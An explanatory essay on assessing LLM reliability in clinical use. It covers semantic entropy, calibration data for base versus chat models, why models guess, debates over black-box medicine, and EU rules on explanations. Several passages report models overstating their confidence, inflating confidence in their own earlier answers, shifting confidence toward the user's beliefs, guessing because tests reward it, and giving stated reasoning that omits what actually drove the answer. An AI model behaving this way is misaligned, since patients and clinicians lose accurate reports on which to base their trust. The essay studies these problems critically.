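A doctor can't reliably tell the two apart by the probability the model gave its answer, because that probability depends on the answer's length. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a sentence of 20 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.36, while a one-token answer with the same meaning could have a probability of 0.95.

A model's probability for an answer is also split among the answer's possible wordings. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer as "KRAS G12C" with a probability of 0.25, "It targets KRAS G12C" with 0.20, and "Sotorasib inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS" with 0.15. It gives the wrong answer only as "KRAS G12D", with 0.30. The wrong answer is the most probable single text, although the three wordings of the right answer have a total probability of 0.60.

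The probability of the deciding token alone, "C" or "D", can be misleading. A token late in an answer often has a probability near 1 because an earlier token has already settled the question. In the head-of-state example, the year 2021 made "Queen Elizabeth" nearly certain. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the whole answer is one letter. Even then, the probability is a prediction about text, and we have to compare the predictions with the correct answers to find out whether those at 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

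### Ten answers grouped by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random numbers. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

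With P(c) for the share of answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −[P(1) × ln P(1) + P(2) × ln P(2) + …]

If six answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else, the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90 nats. The table compares this with the entropy of the exact texts, assuming that all ten answers are worded differently.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Entropy of the exact texts |
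|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of one meaning | 0 | 2.30 |
| Three meanings, split 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A hospital could do this with any commercial chatbot, because counting answers requires only their text. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights each answer by its probability, but the two versions performed about equally well.

They tested the method on five sets of questions, one of them from the life sciences, using models from 2023. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, ordinary entropy 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' activations 0.687. The classifier did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on. A score of 0.79 is useful, but it means that semantic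 entropy still rates the wrong answer higher in about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

The result also depends on which answers count as having the same meaning. For one test question about the launch of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method treated these as two meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty. For a drug, "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg once a day" add up to the same daily dose, but whether they are equivalent is a medical question.

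A more serious limitation is that the method detects only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Suppose the recommended dose of a drug has changed, but most of the training text predates the change. The model may give the old dose ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be if the model gave the correct dose every time, and taking more samples wouldn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover consistent errors of this kind.

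*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Such a gate would stop some unreliable answers, but it would give consistent errors the best possible score and let them through. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model so that agreement among its samples becomes better evidence that they are right. That training requires known correct answers, so it can't remove a mistake that is also in the answer key.

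### Calibration before and after post-training

Semantic entropy ranks answers by how doubtful they are, but a value of 0.90 doesn't tell a doctor how often such answers are right. That is a question of calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

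Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them right, or 80%. It answers the other 40 with a confidence of 0.60 and gets 24 right, or 60%. The calibration error, which weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the questions, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. All of this error comes from the high-confidence answers, which a doctor is most likely to act on.

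OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The two matched closely before post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and much less well afterwards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

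Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) later extended the measurement from single letters to free text in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the example with six, three and one answers, that confidence would be 60%. Across more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and general knowledge, base models (those without post-training) were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with fewer than a billion parameters.

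Nakkiran and colleagues propose that base models are calibrated because training tends to find easy ways to lower the loss. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, shifting some probability away from its most likely answer would lower the loss, so little miscalibration of this kind should remain. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this type is left, but their claim that training finds these improvements is partly conjecture. It also requires that the network can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings.

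The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards good answers instead of text prediction, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. Chain of thought also worsened calibration on mathematics, since a model that works out its answer as it writes can't predict that answer at the start. Base models became underconfident with chain of thought, as their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up a fairly small share of the samples.

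*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the calibration of six newer open models on MMLU. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format. The calibration error covers the probabilities of all four options, including those the model did not choose.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
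|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average. Post-training itself accounted for 0.131 of that, and the chat format for the rest.

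Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in a possible answer to a question. The stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. A doctor could therefore get a more realistic figure by pasting the answer into a new chat as someone else's suggestion. The doctor's own views may also influence the figure, because training on people's ratings can lead models to adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

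### Why models guess

A doctor who doesn't know what a drug targets can say so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two stages why a language model often guesses instead.

The first stage is training on text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. A language model can do the latter if one sets a cut-off and counts every statement above a certain probability as valid. If the model classifies badly in this way, it must also produce errors:

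error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassified statements) − corrections

The corrections are small when the model is well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Birthdays are an example, since each has 364 wrong dates and no pattern for predicting the right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A side effect that appears in a single case report might be similar, if nothing else in the text would help predict it. These errors would occur even if the training text were completely accurate.

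A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the second stage discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who improve their models' scores on such tests are rewarding guesses.

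Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average, while one that is 95% likely would gain half a point. A hospital could set a higher target for drug doses than for appointment letters. The account of how tests reward guessing is persuasive, but it is an argument about incentives, and someone would still have to show that models trained under the new scoring guess less in practice.

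It is also a kind of explanation that doesn't require analyzing the model's circuits. It gives a doctor reason to be especially wary of rare, arbitrary facts, although it can't identify which particular answer is a guess.

### Reliability without a known mechanism

A hospital could measure accuracy, calibration and semantic entropy on its own questions without learning how the network computes an answer. Alex John London, a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that this kind of evidence can be enough to justify trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Theories about how treatments work have also led doctors to recommend some that later failed in trials. London concludes that insisting on explanations when that reduces accuracy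 could harm patients.

*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives this position a more general basis. Durán and Jongsma hold that one can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the process that produced it is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes validation tests, checks that results hold up when conditions vary, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do, which also depends on what the patient values.

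The comparison with drugs works best for a system that does one fixed job. A trial tests one substance for a stated condition at stated doses. A chatbot takes questions about anything, in any wording, and its developer may replace it within months, so good results from last year's model on one set of questions are weak evidence about the next model or a different kind of question.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects black boxes for decisions of this kind in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong about the model in some cases, because a completely faithful explanation would be the original model. Rudin recommends systems that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a score that adds up a few points, and argues that these are often as accurate as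 black boxes. The evidence for this mainly concerns data organised into meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. Nobody has a readable points score that can answer a free-text question about sotorasib. But a hospital could use a language model to look up information and a readable score to decide whether to admit a patient.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, share Rudin's doubts about explanations added afterwards but recommend a solution closer to London's. One of their examples is a heat map showing which part of a chest X-ray most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. The highlighted area may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant details, and the map doesn't show which of them mattered. A doctor is likely to assume that the model used whatever a doctor would have looked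 at. Ghassemi and her colleagues think such methods can help developers examine a system as a whole, but they advise against relying on them for individual patients and recommend thorough validation instead.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues ask whether we demand more explanation from machines than from people. Nobody can trace a diagnosis through a doctor's brain. We ask the doctor for reasons instead, such as a symptom or a test result, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should ask machines for explanations at a similar level. Demanding a neuron-by-neuron account would hold machines to a standard that no person could meet.

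### When the patients change

Suppose a model catches 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist ward where half the patients have the disease, a positive result is right 90% of the time. In a general clinic where 5% have it, the true positives make up 4.5% of all patients and the false positives 9.5%, so a positive result is right only 32% of the time. The model is the same in both places, so someone with a complete account of its computation still couldn't detect this difference without knowing how common the disease was in each.

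This supports the view that testing matters more than mechanism, but only if someone repeats the tests. London's argument supports trusting a system only for the uses and patients researchers have tested it on, just as a trial in adults doesn't establish that a drug is safe for children. Durán and Jongsma's criteria include checks under varied conditions, though a long record of success elsewhere could give false reassurance. Ghassemi and colleagues' advice to validate on outside data applies directly. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text.

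Patients can also differ within a single hospital. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right, so its calibration looks perfect. If 900 of the questions concern patients who aren't pregnant and the model gets 837 of those (93%) right, it gets only 63 of the 100 questions about pregnant patients right. This gap can't be seen from the overall figure, so someone has to think of separating the groups to find it.

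The best case for understanding how a model reaches its answers comes from a pneumonia study. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) used past records to predict which patients would die. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them as urgent cases and often sent them straight to intensive care, so asthma appeared to lower the risk. Doctors could see this pattern in a readable model, recognise it as a mistake and remove it. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. But a hospital that used the predictions to send low-risk patients home could have put people with asthma in danger.

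London could correctly reply that a trial of the system in use would have exposed the danger, as a drug trial would, but some patients in the trial might have been harmed. Rudin's approach finds such a mistake earlier, if someone who reads the rule knows enough medicine to object to it. Even a readable rule doesn't show that the practice behind it has changed. If a hospital stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the rule would look the same.

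Researchers can look for the same mistake in a language model by adding asthma to a patient's description and checking whether the recommended treatment becomes less urgent, but they have to suspect asthma first. A method that picks out influential features could suggest what to test, even if it explains only a small part of the computation. The test would not depend on the explanation being complete.

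Zerilli and colleagues' comparison is also useful here. A doctor who moves from a specialist ward to a general clinic may keep expecting the disease too often, and hospitals deal with this by supervising doctors and following up results. They could treat a model the same way. One difference is that a single model may give the same mistaken advice in every hospital that uses it.

### When a patient objects

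Suppose a system recommends against a scan and the patient wants to challenge this. Telling the patient that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't answer the objection, because this case may be among the 5% it gets wrong. Evidence of reliability can justify a hospital's decision to use a system, but it does little to settle a particular disputed case. Durán and Jongsma's distinction between believing a result and acting on it at least allows the patient to object.

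Rudin's proposal does best on this test, because the patient can add up the points in a points score and find a mistake. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, where typing errors in the data have affected parole decisions. Such errors are hard to find when the people concerned can't see how the score uses the data.

A poor explanation could be worse than none. Ghassemi and colleagues' warning applies strongly to language models, which can produce a fluent medical justification for almost any recommendation. The experiments with planted hints showed that a model's stated reasoning may leave out what determined its answer. A patient convinced by the justification might drop a valid objection.

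Zerilli and colleagues could point out that people also misjudge why they reached a decision. But a doctor's reasons can be useful even if they don't accurately describe how the doctor decided. If the doctor says that a scan is unnecessary because a blood test was normal, another doctor can check the result and judge whether it supports the conclusion. A doctor can check a model's reasons in the same way. This tests whether the recommendation is justified, which is usually what the patient most needs to know, but it doesn't show what caused the model to make it.

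The hospital can investigate part of the cause without looking inside the network. In a hypothetical case, it runs the model 50 times on the patient's record, and the model recommends a scan in 10 runs. The record wrongly gives the patient's age as 27 instead of 72. When the hospital corrects the age and runs the model another 50 times, it recommends a scan in 45 runs. The wrong age made the model much less likely to recommend a scan, so the patient has good grounds for a new decision.

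Varying the record has limits similar to those of ablation. If either of two entries is enough to rule out a scan, correcting only one doesn't change the answer. A free-text record can also be changed in far more ways than anyone can try. But for a patient who disputes a particular fact, the relevant change is usually obvious.

### What European law requires

The EU's highest court described a similar approach in February 2025. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Vienna court had set out the minimum information the customer should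 receive, including the formula behind the score.

In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of what an explanation is. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, for example by saying how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

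By this standard, a complete record of a network's activations would fail as an explanation. The hospital's test with the corrected age comes much closer to what the court asked for. The words "actually applied" could still cause difficulty, because a credit agency can know the principles behind its own formula, but a company that uses a large language model may know only which data went in and how changing them affects the output. The judgment concerned a credit score and doesn't settle whether such limited knowledge would be enough. It also concerns automated decisions, so it may not help a patient whose doctor considered a model's answer along with other evidence.

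Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A hospital could meet this requirement by saying what the system recommended, how much weight the staff gave it and which facts they based the decision on.

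Article 86's right to an explanation covers only systems in the Act's Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device normally becomes high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead, and the right doesn't apply to it unless it also appears in Annex III. A patient may therefore have this right when a system is used to decide who is seen first, but not when another is used to help diagnose the illness.

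In July 2026, the EU changed the Act's application dates through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for the chapter that contains Article 86, so the right formally applies already. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, among others. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, which would leave the right with little practical effect for now.

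White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the postponed rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. They apply to systems covered by product laws from 2 August 2028. These rules include the duty to prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may limit such duties for some products where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

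Annex IV comes closest to requiring an account of a model's internals. Mahale cites its requirements to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret the outputs. A developer can describe a system's general logic by explaining its purpose, design and training, without tracing how it produced any particular answer. Neither passage requires a circuit or an attribution graph. A developer could include one, but reasonable analysts can find very different circuits for the same behaviour, so an authority would have little reason to rely on it.
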